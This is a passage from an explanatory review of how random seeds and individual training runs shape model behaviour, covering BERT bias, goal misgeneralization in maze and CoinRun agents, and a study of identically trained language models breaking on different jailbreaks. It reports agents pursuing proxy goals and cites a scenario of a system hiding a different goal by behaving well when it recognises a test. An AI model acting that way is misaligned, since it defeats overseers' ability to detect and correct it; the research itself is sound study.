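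The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, deciding which person a pronoun refers to, they ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, although all the models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% accuracy. Earlier research found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55 among systems of quite different designs, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the design.

Models with stronger gender associations were hardly more accurate than the others, so it is hard to explain a strong association in one of these models by its benefit to accuracy. But no model's association was close to zero, so the training recipe reliably produced some association, and the seed affected its strength.

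The researchers used the same five pretrainings to test McCoy and colleagues' guess. Scores on HANS again varied widely between fine-tuning runs and also depended on which pretrained BERT a model came from. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the pretraining seed accounts for about a sixth of the variance on HANS and about half of the variance on a test with misspelled words. Both figures are imprecise because there were only five pretrainings.

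### Repeating pretraining

Most research on BERT had used the single set of weights Google published. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pointed out that a finding about those weights may not hold for other models trained the same way. They released 25 new BERTs that differed from one another only in their starting weights and the order of the data. On most standard tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the new ones. It beat all 25 on one task and did worse than all of them on another, though small differences in the training set-up may have contributed.

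They also published a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, for deciding whether a result would hold for new seeds. Suppose researchers change the training data and find that gender bias falls on average across 25 models. The method draws 25 models at random from the original 25, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It draws the test questions in the same way and recalculates the average change. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results shows how much the finding could depend on the particular seeds and questions. Researchers can't estimate the uncertainty due to the seed from a single model.

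BERT is now an old design, and current chatbots come from models that learn to predict the next word. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 pretraining runs of such models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training was largely stable, and average accuracy was similar across seeds. Only two runs stood out, both of the largest size. Both had sudden jumps in their loss during training and then scored poorly. In these two runs, chance made training partly fail rather than produce a different solution that works equally well.

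The individual answers were less stable than the averages. To compare two models, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means that two models always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than by chance. By the end of training, κ between seeds was about 0.5. On questions with four options, if the models choose each option equally often, chance agreement is 25% and a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of questions. Much of the disagreement between seeds may come from questions on which small models are close to guessing, so it does not show that the models learned different rules.

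Measured gender bias varied a lot between these runs, but the researchers suspected that the tests were too small or too poorly designed to measure it reliably. The same doubt applies to the gender results from 2020, though D'Amour and colleagues partly answered it. The main pattern in how their 20 fine-tunings of one BERT disagreed matched familiar stereotypes at its extremes. Some models treated "man" and "nurse" as a mismatch and others did not. Random noise in a test would be unlikely to line up with stereotypes, but the pattern accounted for only 22% of the disagreement.

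Other recent work has also found stability. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 3,264 combinations of a grammatical phenomenon and a training set-up. The gap between the best and worst seed had a median of 0.020 on a learning score from 0 to 1, but it was above 0.160 in a tenth of the combinations. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how the smallest of the 2025 models learns to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, and reproduced that analysis across all its seeds.

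Three seeds are enough to show that a result is usually stable, but they can easily miss a rare outcome. If one run in ten turns out differently, there is a 73% chance that none of three runs will show it. Model size is also limited. van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of the cost, and the largest comparable set they mention is ten models with 7 billion weights each, which another group trained in 2024 and did not release. None of the models in this section had been trained to refuse harmful requests, a behaviour discussed later.

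### When runs split into two groups

If half the runs score 0% on a test and half score 100%, the average is 50%, which no run scored. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found similar splits in several tasks.

In the clearest example, small networks learned to turn statements into questions in artificial English, so that "My dog does bark" becomes "Does my dog bark?" Two rules fit every question in the training data. One moves the first auxiliary verb (a word like "does" or "can"), and the other moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause. Given "My dog that can't swim does bark," the first rule produces "Can't my dog that swim does bark?" and the second produces the correct "Does my dog that can't swim bark?" CoinRun's training levels were similarly ambiguous between getting the coin and going right.

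Zhao and colleagues trained each version of the network with 80 seeds and tested it on sentences where the two rules give different answers. A score of 100% means the network always follows the main-clause rule, and 0% means it always follows the other. With six layers, most networks scored close to 100% and some close to 0%. With three layers, scores gathered around 70%, apparently because the networks could not learn either rule properly. The six-layer networks followed a rule more consistently, but they didn't all follow the same one.

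The training data also contained ordinary statements, and the researchers could choose statements whose structure favoured one rule or the other. When the share favouring the main-clause rule reached 10%, the average score jumped from near 0% to about 80%, though networks trained from some seeds still scored close to 0%. Even when all of these statements favoured the main-clause rule, a few seeds produced networks that learned the other rule.

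Similar splits appeared in arithmetic. The researchers trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that could mostly do the longer sums and a group that mostly could not.

Retraining a modern language model 80 times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues retrained only from a late stage. They took the half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, replaced its last layers with random weights, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions, repeating this procedure 80 times. When questions made up a tenth of the mixture, some of the resulting models scored near 0% on a multiple-choice exam, and the rest scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing.

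Runs in the low group had not relearned how to give a valid answer, so this split concerns answer format more than knowledge or goals. A version of the model three times as large always ended up in the high group on the same mixture, but its runs split into groups when the mixture contained fewer questions. Greater size therefore made the outcome more reliable for a given mixture but did not eliminate the role of chance.

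Splits of this kind are easy to miss. The loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 runs, with no sign of two groups. The split remained when the researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answer, so it did not arise only because the exam marks each answer as right or wrong.

### How much of the variation is sampling noise?

The main objection to this line of research is that differences between runs may reflect the test more than the models. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Given that gap, a developer might be tempted to train many times and keep the best model.

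Jordan split the 10,000 test photographs into two halves to see whether picking the best-scoring models would help. The quarter of the models that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage on the first half was almost entirely luck.

For example, suppose a test has 10,000 photographs. 9,000 are so clear that every model gets them right, and the other 1,000 are so unclear that each model has a 50% chance on each one. The number of unclear photographs a model gets right then behaves like the number of heads in 1,000 coin tosses, which averages 500 and typically differs from that by about 16. Scores will average 95% with a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points, even though all the models are equally good. On a test with millions of photographs in the same proportions, every model would score almost exactly 95%.

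Real photographs are not all either clear or hopeless, so Jordan used the share of models that got each one wrong. If n is the number of photographs, εᵢ is that share for photograph i, and errors on different photographs are independent, the variance of the test score (the square of its standard deviation) is

(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the observed 0.149. Subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance gives an estimate of how much the models really differ in accuracy, a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

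The calculation is convincing, so small differences between runs on an ordinary test deserve little attention. But it covers only how many errors a model makes, not which ones. In the invented example, any two models would disagree on about half of the unclear photographs even though they are equally accurate.

Jordan also found that the models really did differ in accuracy under some conditions, including short training and unstable fine-tuning. After four passes through the data instead of 64, the real standard deviation was 0.52 points. When Jordan fine-tuned each version of BERT 1,000 times on a small dataset, the real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 points for the larger one.

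The most important exception here is that networks can vary much more when the inputs change. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet and estimated their real variation on several tests. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object, so the variance was about 57 times as large on the sketches. Jordan did not know why. D'Amour and colleagues had found something similar when they checked whether randomly scattered errors could explain the variation between their 50 classifiers. Such errors could explain it on ordinary ImageNet photographs (p = 0.203), but not on photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings (p = 0.002).

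A quarter of a percentage point is still a small difference, and far less than the variation on HANS. One of Jordan's proofs may explain why. It shows that the real variance in accuracy equals the average covariance between a model's errors on two randomly chosen inputs, which measures how strongly failing on one input goes with failing on the other. On ordinary photographs, these errors are almost unrelated. For example, 36.2% of the CIFAR-10 models recognised one photograph and 60.7% recognised another. If recognising one were unrelated to recognising the other, 21.97% of the models should have recognised both, and 21.83% did.

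When sentences test a single rule, however, a model's errors tend to be correlated, so they do not average out. A model that ignores word order, for example, will probably fail on nearly every swap of subject and object. Even if HANS had only 100 swap sentences, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most about 4 points at the average score of 19%. McCoy and colleagues observed 17 points. In the question-forming experiment, many networks always followed one rule or the other, so the errors were correlated about as strongly as possible. Jordan's objection therefore does little to undermine either result.

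*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) later applied Jordan's split-test method to a different property. Le and Cao trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits. For each of 100 images, they used a program to try to prove that no change to the pixels below a certain size could alter the network's answer. At one size, the program succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between seeds. The standard deviation in ordinary accuracy was 0.057 points.

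That contrast is partly due to the method, because Le and Cao stopped each run when it reached 99.4% accuracy, which kept the accuracy scores close together. The program also had only five minutes per image, so a low score may sometimes mean that a proof was hard to find. But sampling noise cannot explain the result. With 100 images, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points. When the researchers split the images in half, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966.

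The results were less clear on their second dataset, images of frost on Mars. The standard deviation reached 11.8 points at one size of change but was between 4.9 and 6.3 at the others, not far above what independent errors could produce. The correlation between the two halves was as low as 0.311. If a network looked unusually robust on this dataset, much of its score might have been due to the particular images.

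Some researchers now measure the variation between seeds before they interpret anything else. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that compared training recipes for a language model, assuming that repeating a recipe would give the same score. When the team repeated one recipe and changed only the seed, the scores varied by about twice the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of test questions. Independent errors would not normally produce that much variation, so the runs probably differed in real ability. The team treats this variation as the null hypothesis for all its other measurements, so a change to the recipe counts as having an effect only if it makes a larger difference than a change of seed.

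## Can two runs of the same training end with different goals?

An agent that relies on the wrong cue may take many skilled actions towards something its developers did not want, whereas a classifier that does so gives wrong answers. In small maze-running agents, the random seed alone can determine what the agent heads for. Researchers missed this at first because their early tests gave similar results across runs.

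### Skilled agents with the wrong target

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for an agent that keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to optimise something other than the training reward. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or stops acting sensibly. The researchers trained CoinRun agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still moved competently through the levels but generally ran past the coin to the end.

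To find out whether the agent was heading right or heading for the end wall, the researchers let it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time. They also found that the agents missed the coin much less often when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place.

In a maze experiment by the same group, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in a different place each time. The test mazes contained a red line, which matched the original's shape, and a yellow gem, which matched its colour. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials where the red line blocked the way to it. Langosco and colleagues described this as generalising by colour rather than shape. They reported that the behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across several seeds.

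Inductive bias is an easy explanation for the maze result. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) point out in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that the network receives colours directly but has to learn to recognise shapes. They trained more than 1,000 agents to test whether this caused the result.

### One hundred agents and three lines

The agent sometimes could not see the objects in the original mazes, because the program shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the network receives it. In large mazes, this left only a few coloured pixels for each object. The line disappeared completely about half the time, and the gem about a fifth of the time. Some of the apparent preference for the gem may therefore have arisen because the agent could not see the line.

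Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with small 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. One training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, down from 40 hours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which determined the starting weights and the training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes.

The researchers measured competence by the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object. A trained agent needs about 4 steps, and a randomly moving one about 96. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent that pursues only one object will sometimes step on the other on its way. To measure how often this happens, the researchers added an invisible object to mazes with a yellow line, and the agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the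 time. They therefore counted 80% as a full preference for one object, 50% as no preference, and 20% as a full preference for the other.

Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem and remained competent. Several were just as competent but had no preference. So far, the results supported the idea that agents prefer colour to shape.

The researchers then tested the same agents with a green line in place of the red one. Many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Their blog post, *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning*, gives an example of each, with the agents named after their seeds. Agent-3016 preferred the green line and Agent-3472 the gem, and both were fully competent. When the line was blue, all the agents preferred the gem, and some became less competent.

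A general preference for colour over shape does not explain these results. Neither red nor green matches the yellow of the training line, so changing the line from red to green should have made little difference.

### Red, green and yellow

The network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. It has no channel for yellow, which is a mixture of red and green. The pure colours in the simplified mazes have these values:

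| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

An agent can find the yellow line through the red channel or the green one, and it earns the same reward either way. Suppose one run produces an agent that relies on the green channel. Against a black background, this agent can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem. It can see a green line as well as it can see the gem, and it may well choose the line because the line has the shape it saw in training. An agent that relies on the red channel can't see the green line, so it goes to the gem.

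This explanation appears incomplete, because it implies similar results for the red and green lines, but the first 100 agents treated them differently. The researchers suspected the textured backgrounds of the mazes, whose colours are not evenly distributed across the channels. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference.

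If the explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line, because both choices would come from relying on the green channel. Across the 100 black-background agents, one preference accounted for 56% of the variance in the other (a correlation of about 0.75). The researchers had expected a closer match. One exception, Agent-8894, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape too.

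The choice of colour channel explains only some of the differences between runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the line. Since the agents had no choice of channel, the researchers expected no misgeneralization. But when they tested these agents with a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for the line and half for the gem. Something else must also cause runs to disagree, but the researchers say they cannot explain the result.

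### Why repeating the experiment was not enough

The preference for the yellow gem over the red line was repeatable. It appeared with several seeds in the original study and in most of the 100 later runs, but the explanation for it was wrong. Changing the line from yellow to red also removes it from the green channel, so the test could not distinguish an agent that looks for yellow from one that relies on green light. Repeating the test with more seeds could not solve this problem.

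Showing that the same training could produce both behaviours took both many runs and a changed test. A researcher who tested only Agent-3016 with a green line might have concluded that this training teaches agents to go by shape, while one who tested only Agent-3472 with the same line might have concluded that it teaches them to go by colour.

Agreement between runs is therefore evidence against chance only for the behaviour that the researchers tested. Agents that agree about red lines may disagree about green ones, and the CoinRun agents may not agree on levels that differ in other ways.

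A preference that is common under one recipe may also be absent under another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach objects in various combinations of colour and shape, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They attribute this to the type of network they used, which other researchers had found to favour shape. The size of the objects may also matter, since each occupied a square of 16 × 16 pixels, which made its shape much easier to see than in the large mazes of the original experiment.

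Brown and Young also trained some agents on one object and then on another. These agents kept some of their preference for the first object's features, a case of path dependence caused by a deliberate choice. Brown and Young used only one seed for each training sequence, so they could not measure contingency directly. But they could predict the agents' preferences fairly well from the sequence alone, which would have been difficult if the seed had determined most of them.

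### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for rare preferences. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed. White appears in all three colour channels, so the agents had more ways to learn the task. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects and recorded its preference and competence for each pair.

Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2875 strongly preferred purple lines, and it did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

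With 22 measurements for each of 512 agents, a search for unusual cases is bound to find some. The researchers dismiss an agent that seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, because all three preferences were close to 50%. Agent-439 is harder to dismiss because its preference was strong and, with 1,000 test mazes, luck would typically change the score by less than two percentage points. This single case shows that such agents exist, but it gives only a very rough idea of how common they are.

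### When reward does not settle the goal

In the yellow-line mazes, the training reward was the same whichever channel the agent used. Training can also leave the goal undetermined when the intended goal earns slightly more reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove this for cases in which the intended goal and a proxy goal rarely require different behaviour.

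Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can cost the agent reward, and suppose the total reward in any level is between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly gets the highest possible reward in all the other levels. It loses at most 1 in each of the levels where the goals conflict, so

average loss ≤ α

Training rarely finds the best possible agent, so suppose it accepts any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can accept an agent that pursues the proxy. For example, if the coin is in an unusual place in one CoinRun level out of 1,000, an agent that always goes right loses at most 0.001 in average reward.

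The theorem shows only that training could produce such an agent. It does not account for inductive bias, so it doesn't give the probability of this outcome or predict whether different seeds will produce different goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly shows that training in an environment that fits two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

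Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents in three simple grid worlds, varying the share of levels in which the goals conflicted. In one, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mice went to the corner and ignored the cheese unless it was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training levels. A task with keys and chests had a similar threshold. In a third world, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. The results are averaged over several seeds, which could hide a split between runs near the threshold.

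Below the threshold but above zero, a mouse that always went to the cheese would have earned slightly more than one that always went to the corner, so final reward does not explain why training produced the corner-seeking mouse. Going to the corner may have been easier to learn, or it may have worked better early in training. Similarly, when Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, their agents continued to use location as a guide until the region was quite large.

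Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels according to regret, the difference between the agent's reward and the best reward possible in that level. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so training uses more of those levels. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization if the reward is correct and training can include the levels where the goals conflict. The method usually helped in their experiments, but one version did worse than standard training on the keys and chests because it estimated the best possible reward poorly.

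### Three seeds for a language model

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, compared training runs of a much larger model, the 8-billion-weight language model Qwen3-8B. The model read part of a group conversation, wrote out its reasoning, and then decided whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. They trained it by reinforcement learning with two rewards, using three seeds for each. One reward depended only on whether the decision was correct. The other added a 30% bonus for correct decisions that would have been different had the reasoning stopped partway.

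They then measured how much the decisions depended on what the reasoning said. They cut the reasoning off halfway and counted how many decisions changed. As a comparison, they replaced the reasoning with neutral text of the same length. Before reinforcement learning, cutting the reasoning changed 27.7% of decisions and replacing it changed 40.3%. The gap of 0.126 suggests that the content of the first half influenced some of the decisions. After training, the gaps were:

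| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| With the bonus for using the reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

If the researchers had used only the second seed, the bonus would have appeared to make decisions depend much more on the reasoning, and with only the third it would have appeared to do the opposite. Each of the six gaps was statistically significant when the researchers treated the test questions as their sample, so those significance tests would not have revealed the problem. Mendi and Bent conclude that anyone comparing rewards should treat each training run as one observation.

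The gap for the accuracy reward changed sign between seeds, but all six gaps were smaller than the original model's, so the seed affected only how far the gap fell. The experiment measured how the model reached its decisions, not what goal it pursued. It therefore shows that the seed can greatly change a property of a trained language model, but it doesn't show that the seed can change the model's goals.

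### From maze agents to large models

The maze experiments show that the same training recipe can produce competent agents that head for different things, but not how often this happens in large language models. The choice between colour channels has no direct equivalent in a model that reads text. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their mazes may have been too simple for the agents to learn anything general. They expect more complex agents to have real preferences between colour and shape.

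Unlike the maze agents, large language models begin reinforcement learning after extensive training on text. This could make their goals more consistent between runs, because every run starts with the same knowledge, but it could also give them many more possible goals to learn. The maze agents provide little evidence about which effect is stronger, because they start from random weights. In their blog post, the maze researchers ask whether only toy models behave this way and answer "Perhaps". As evidence that larger models might too, they cite 25 copies of BERT whose associations between jobs and gender varied, but these associations are not goals.

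DeepMind (2022) describes a more serious case. One advanced system does what its designers intend, while another has a different goal but behaves well because it knows that they would penalise it otherwise. The two would behave identically in training, so training could produce either. Changing the test revealed the difference in the mazes, but it might not here, because a system that recognised the test could behave well during it too.

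### Is "goal" the right word?

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule that links each observation to an action. If the first probability is higher, they call the behaviour goal-directed. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of more than 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path that wandered after the starting point changed. But the researchers had constructed these paths themselves to represent different kinds of behaviour, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

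Trained agents show some evidence of consistent preferences. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, then used the scores to predict its choices between other pairs. In 89.73% of those pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The training reward did not require the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently, so "preference" is a reasonable word for this behaviour.

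Other evidence makes it harder to say that a network has a single goal. The CoinRun network had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest just before the end wall, but the part that chose actions kept moving the agent through the wall. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes a network whose components sometimes push towards the cheese and sometimes towards the top right corner. The mouse goes in the direction with the stronger total push.

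Agents may also seem to have different goals when they differ only in which colour channels they use to see. An agent that cannot see the green line has not rejected it in favour of the gem. Agent-3016 and Agent-3472 may both be heading for whatever looks most like the training line, using different channels to find it. The description "goes to bright objects in the green channel" may be more useful than "wants yellow things" for predicting which object an agent will reach, because it also applies when the colours change.

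## How much of a language model's conduct belongs to its particular run?

Unlike the maze agents, a language model learns first through pretraining on text and then through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Chance can affect both stages, but researchers who change the seed of a large model usually repeat only post-training, because it is much cheaper. All their models then share the chance effects of a single pretraining run. To measure those effects, researchers have to repeat pretraining with the same recipe and give every resulting model the same post-training.

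*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares models from separate training runs to find out whether they refuse the same requests. A jailbreak is a request worded to get around a model's safety training. On the team's hardware, pretraining one model took about 25 times as much computing as post-training it. A large comparison was feasible because most of the pretrained models already existed.

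### Twins among language models

The models came from DataDecide, a public collection that includes 25 recipes differing only in their pretraining data. For each recipe, it contains three models with 1 billion weights each, trained with different seeds. Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 models the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models.

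The design resembles studies of human twins, which estimate the influence of genes by measuring how much more alike identical twins are than other siblings. Two models are "twins" if they come from the same pretraining run and differ only in their post-training seed. The researchers compared twins with pairs that share a recipe but come from different pretraining runs, to measure how much similarity sharing a run adds. They also compared pairs from different recipes, to see how much sharing the pretraining data adds.

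Each model answered 3,212 harmful requests 20 times each, and a separate language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. A model's failure rate for a request was the share of its 20 answers that were not refusals. For every pair of models, the researchers calculated the correlation between their failure rates across the requests. A correlation of 1 means that the requests one model fails to refuse most often are also the ones the other fails to refuse most often, but the two models may still have different failure rates. If one model's rate were 10 points higher than the other's on every request, their correlation would still be 1.

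Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate will typically be about 11 percentage points too high or too low, so even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a formula from 1904:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

Here r is the observed correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two models' failure rates. Reliability estimates how closely a model's rates would match its own rates from another 20 answers. To calculate it, the researchers split each model's answers into two sets of ten and found the correlation h between the sets' failure rates. Rates based on ten answers are noisier than rates based on 20, so they adjusted h to 2h / (1 + h). If h is 0.90, for example, the reliability is about 0.95.

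In an initial set of 12 models from one recipe, the observed correlation was 0.930 for twins and 0.767 for models from different runs. Correcting for reliability, which was about 0.945, raises these values to about 0.98 and 0.81.

Averaged over all 25 recipes, the corrected correlation was 0.984 for twins, 0.811 for models that shared only a recipe, and 0.779 for models that shared neither a run nor a recipe. A new pretraining run lowered agreement by 0.173, and changing the pretraining data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three averages were in the same order for every recipe. The least similar twins, at 0.966, were more alike than the most similar pair from different runs of one recipe, at 0.857.

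A model's failure rates were distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for its twin by finding the model with the closest failure rates. They were right every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen requests. When a model came from a run they had not used as a reference, they identified its recipe in only 24 of 50 cases, though guessing would have given about two.

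### How large is the run's share?

Even models that shared neither a run nor pretraining data had a correlation of 0.779, so a large part of the pattern was common to all 150 models. To estimate roughly how much, we can assume that a model's failure rate on each request is the sum of four independent parts: one common to all the models, one from the pretraining data, one from the pretraining run and one from the post-training seed. If each part has the same variance in every model, the correlation between two models equals the share of the variance that comes from the parts they have in common. Subtracting one correlation from the next then gives the size of each part.

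| Part of the pattern | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all 150 models | 0.779 | 77.9% |
| Pretraining data | 0.811 − 0.779 | 3.2% |
| Pretraining run | 0.984 − 0.811 | 17.3% |
| Post-training seed | 1 − 0.984 | 1.6% |

On this estimate, the particular run accounts for about a sixth of the whole pattern but more than three-quarters of what differs between the models. The part common to all the models includes whatever makes some requests harder for any model to refuse, as well as the effects of the architecture and safety data, which are part of the recipe but were the same for all 150 models. The 3.2% therefore covers only the effect of changes to the pretraining data, not of the whole recipe.

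A larger change to the recipe may matter more. The research institute Ai2 has released a model of the same size, OLMo 2 1B, with nearly the same post-training but much longer pretraining. Its correlation with the 150 models averaged only 0.636, though some of the difference could come from its particular run, since this is a single model.

Runs differed mostly in degree. When a model failed on a request at least 90% of the time, its twin failed that often too in 75.0% of cases, another run of the same recipe in 60.9%, and a model from another recipe in 58.7%. But complete reversals, where one model failed at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%, made up only about 0.2% of comparisons between runs of the same recipe.

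The post-training seed had much less influence here than the fine-tuning seed had on the 100 copies of BERT. But each BERT run also started with new random classifier weights, whereas Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the post-training examples.

The judge is a weak point in the experiment. It counted many refusals as failures and put the average failure rate at 53%, whereas a correction based on human labels gives about 28%. Because twins often give nearly identical answers, the judge may mislabel both in the same way and make them look more alike than they are. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them or how the judge had labelled them. By the researchers' labels, the correlation between twins was 0.156 higher than between models from different runs (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). By the judge's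 labels for the same answers, it was 0.203 higher. Twins probably are more alike, but the human check leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

The result also held when the researchers replaced the safety data, and for undisguised requests, including harmless ones. But all the models belong to one family, and none has more than 1 billion weights. For the one recipe tested at several sizes, the gap between twins and other runs was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The lower figure at 1 billion is not good evidence that the gap shrinks as models grow, because with a different judge the gap was larger at 1 billion than at 150 million. Nobody has repeated the experiment with models close to the size of current chatbots.

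### Which requests, and how many?

Two language models can fail equally often but on different requests, just as two image classifiers can be equally accurate but make different errors. A change to the pretraining data might raise both models' failure rates without making them more alike in which requests they refuse.

Chang and colleagues therefore also analysed each model's average failure rate over all the requests. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The table compares these shares with the equivalent shares for differences in which requests the models failed on. The second set is calculated from the simple model above, leaving out the part common to all the language models.

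| Source of the differences between models | Which requests they fail on | How often they fail overall |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 14% | 49% |
| Pretraining run | 78% | 32% |
| Post-training seed | 7% | 19% |

The figures in the last column have wide 95% intervals, from 12% to 70% for the data, 16% to 59% for the run and 11% to 37% for the post-training seed. They also depend on the judge; with a second one, the run's share was 49% and the data's 23%. For harmless requests, which a model should answer, the run accounted for 72% of the variance in how often models refused and the data for 12%. The researchers claim a firm ranking of these factors only for harmless requests, where the run mattered most. Their results suggest that pretraining data affects how often a model fails more than it affects which requests it fails on, but not that the data matters more than the run.

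Whether a behaviour is contingent can depend on how specifically we describe it. All 12 models in the initial set refused most plainly worded harmful requests, at rates between 70% and 78%. Whether a model fails on 30% of disguised requests depends on both the recipe and the run. Which of two particular requests it refuses more often may change with another pretraining run, and a single answer can change when the same model answers the same request again.

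An explanation that works at one of these levels may fail at another. Safety training rewards refusals, so every run should produce a model that often refuses harmful requests. But this does not explain why one model refuses a particular request less often than another model does, since both had the same safety training. Biologists make a similar distinction when they attribute an animal's visible features to selection but many of the differences in its DNA to drift.

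Chance differences between runs can also distort comparisons between recipes. Chang and colleagues ranked recipes by their average failure rate across all six models from each. Comparing just one model from each of two recipes gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time. A single model's failure rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the recipes differed from one another. Using three pretraining runs per recipe reduced this error to 2.0 points.

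### Running the same seed again

The comparisons so far changed the pretraining seed whenever they changed the run, so twins might have agreed because they shared a seed. To separate the effect of the seed from that of the run, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the original models twice more with the same seed. Both new runs started from the original's initial weights and used the same data in the same order, so they could differ only through effects of hardware and software, such as tiny rounding errors.

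Models from these same-seed runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with the original's models and with each other. For the same recipe, the average was 0.814 between runs with new seeds and 0.985 between twins. Repeating the seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between new-seed runs and twins.

Even that may overstate the effect of the seed. The first rerun correlated at 0.839 with the original run, but it correlated almost as strongly, at 0.828 on average, with the recipe's other two runs, which used different seeds. It may simply have been a more typical run. For harmless requests, same-seed runs agreed slightly less than runs with different seeds (0.819 compared with 0.851).

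The weights show a similar pattern. In a short test of three runs with the same seed, the weights differed after the first training step. By the end of the first full rerun, its weights were 94% as far from the original run's weights as those of a run with a different seed were.

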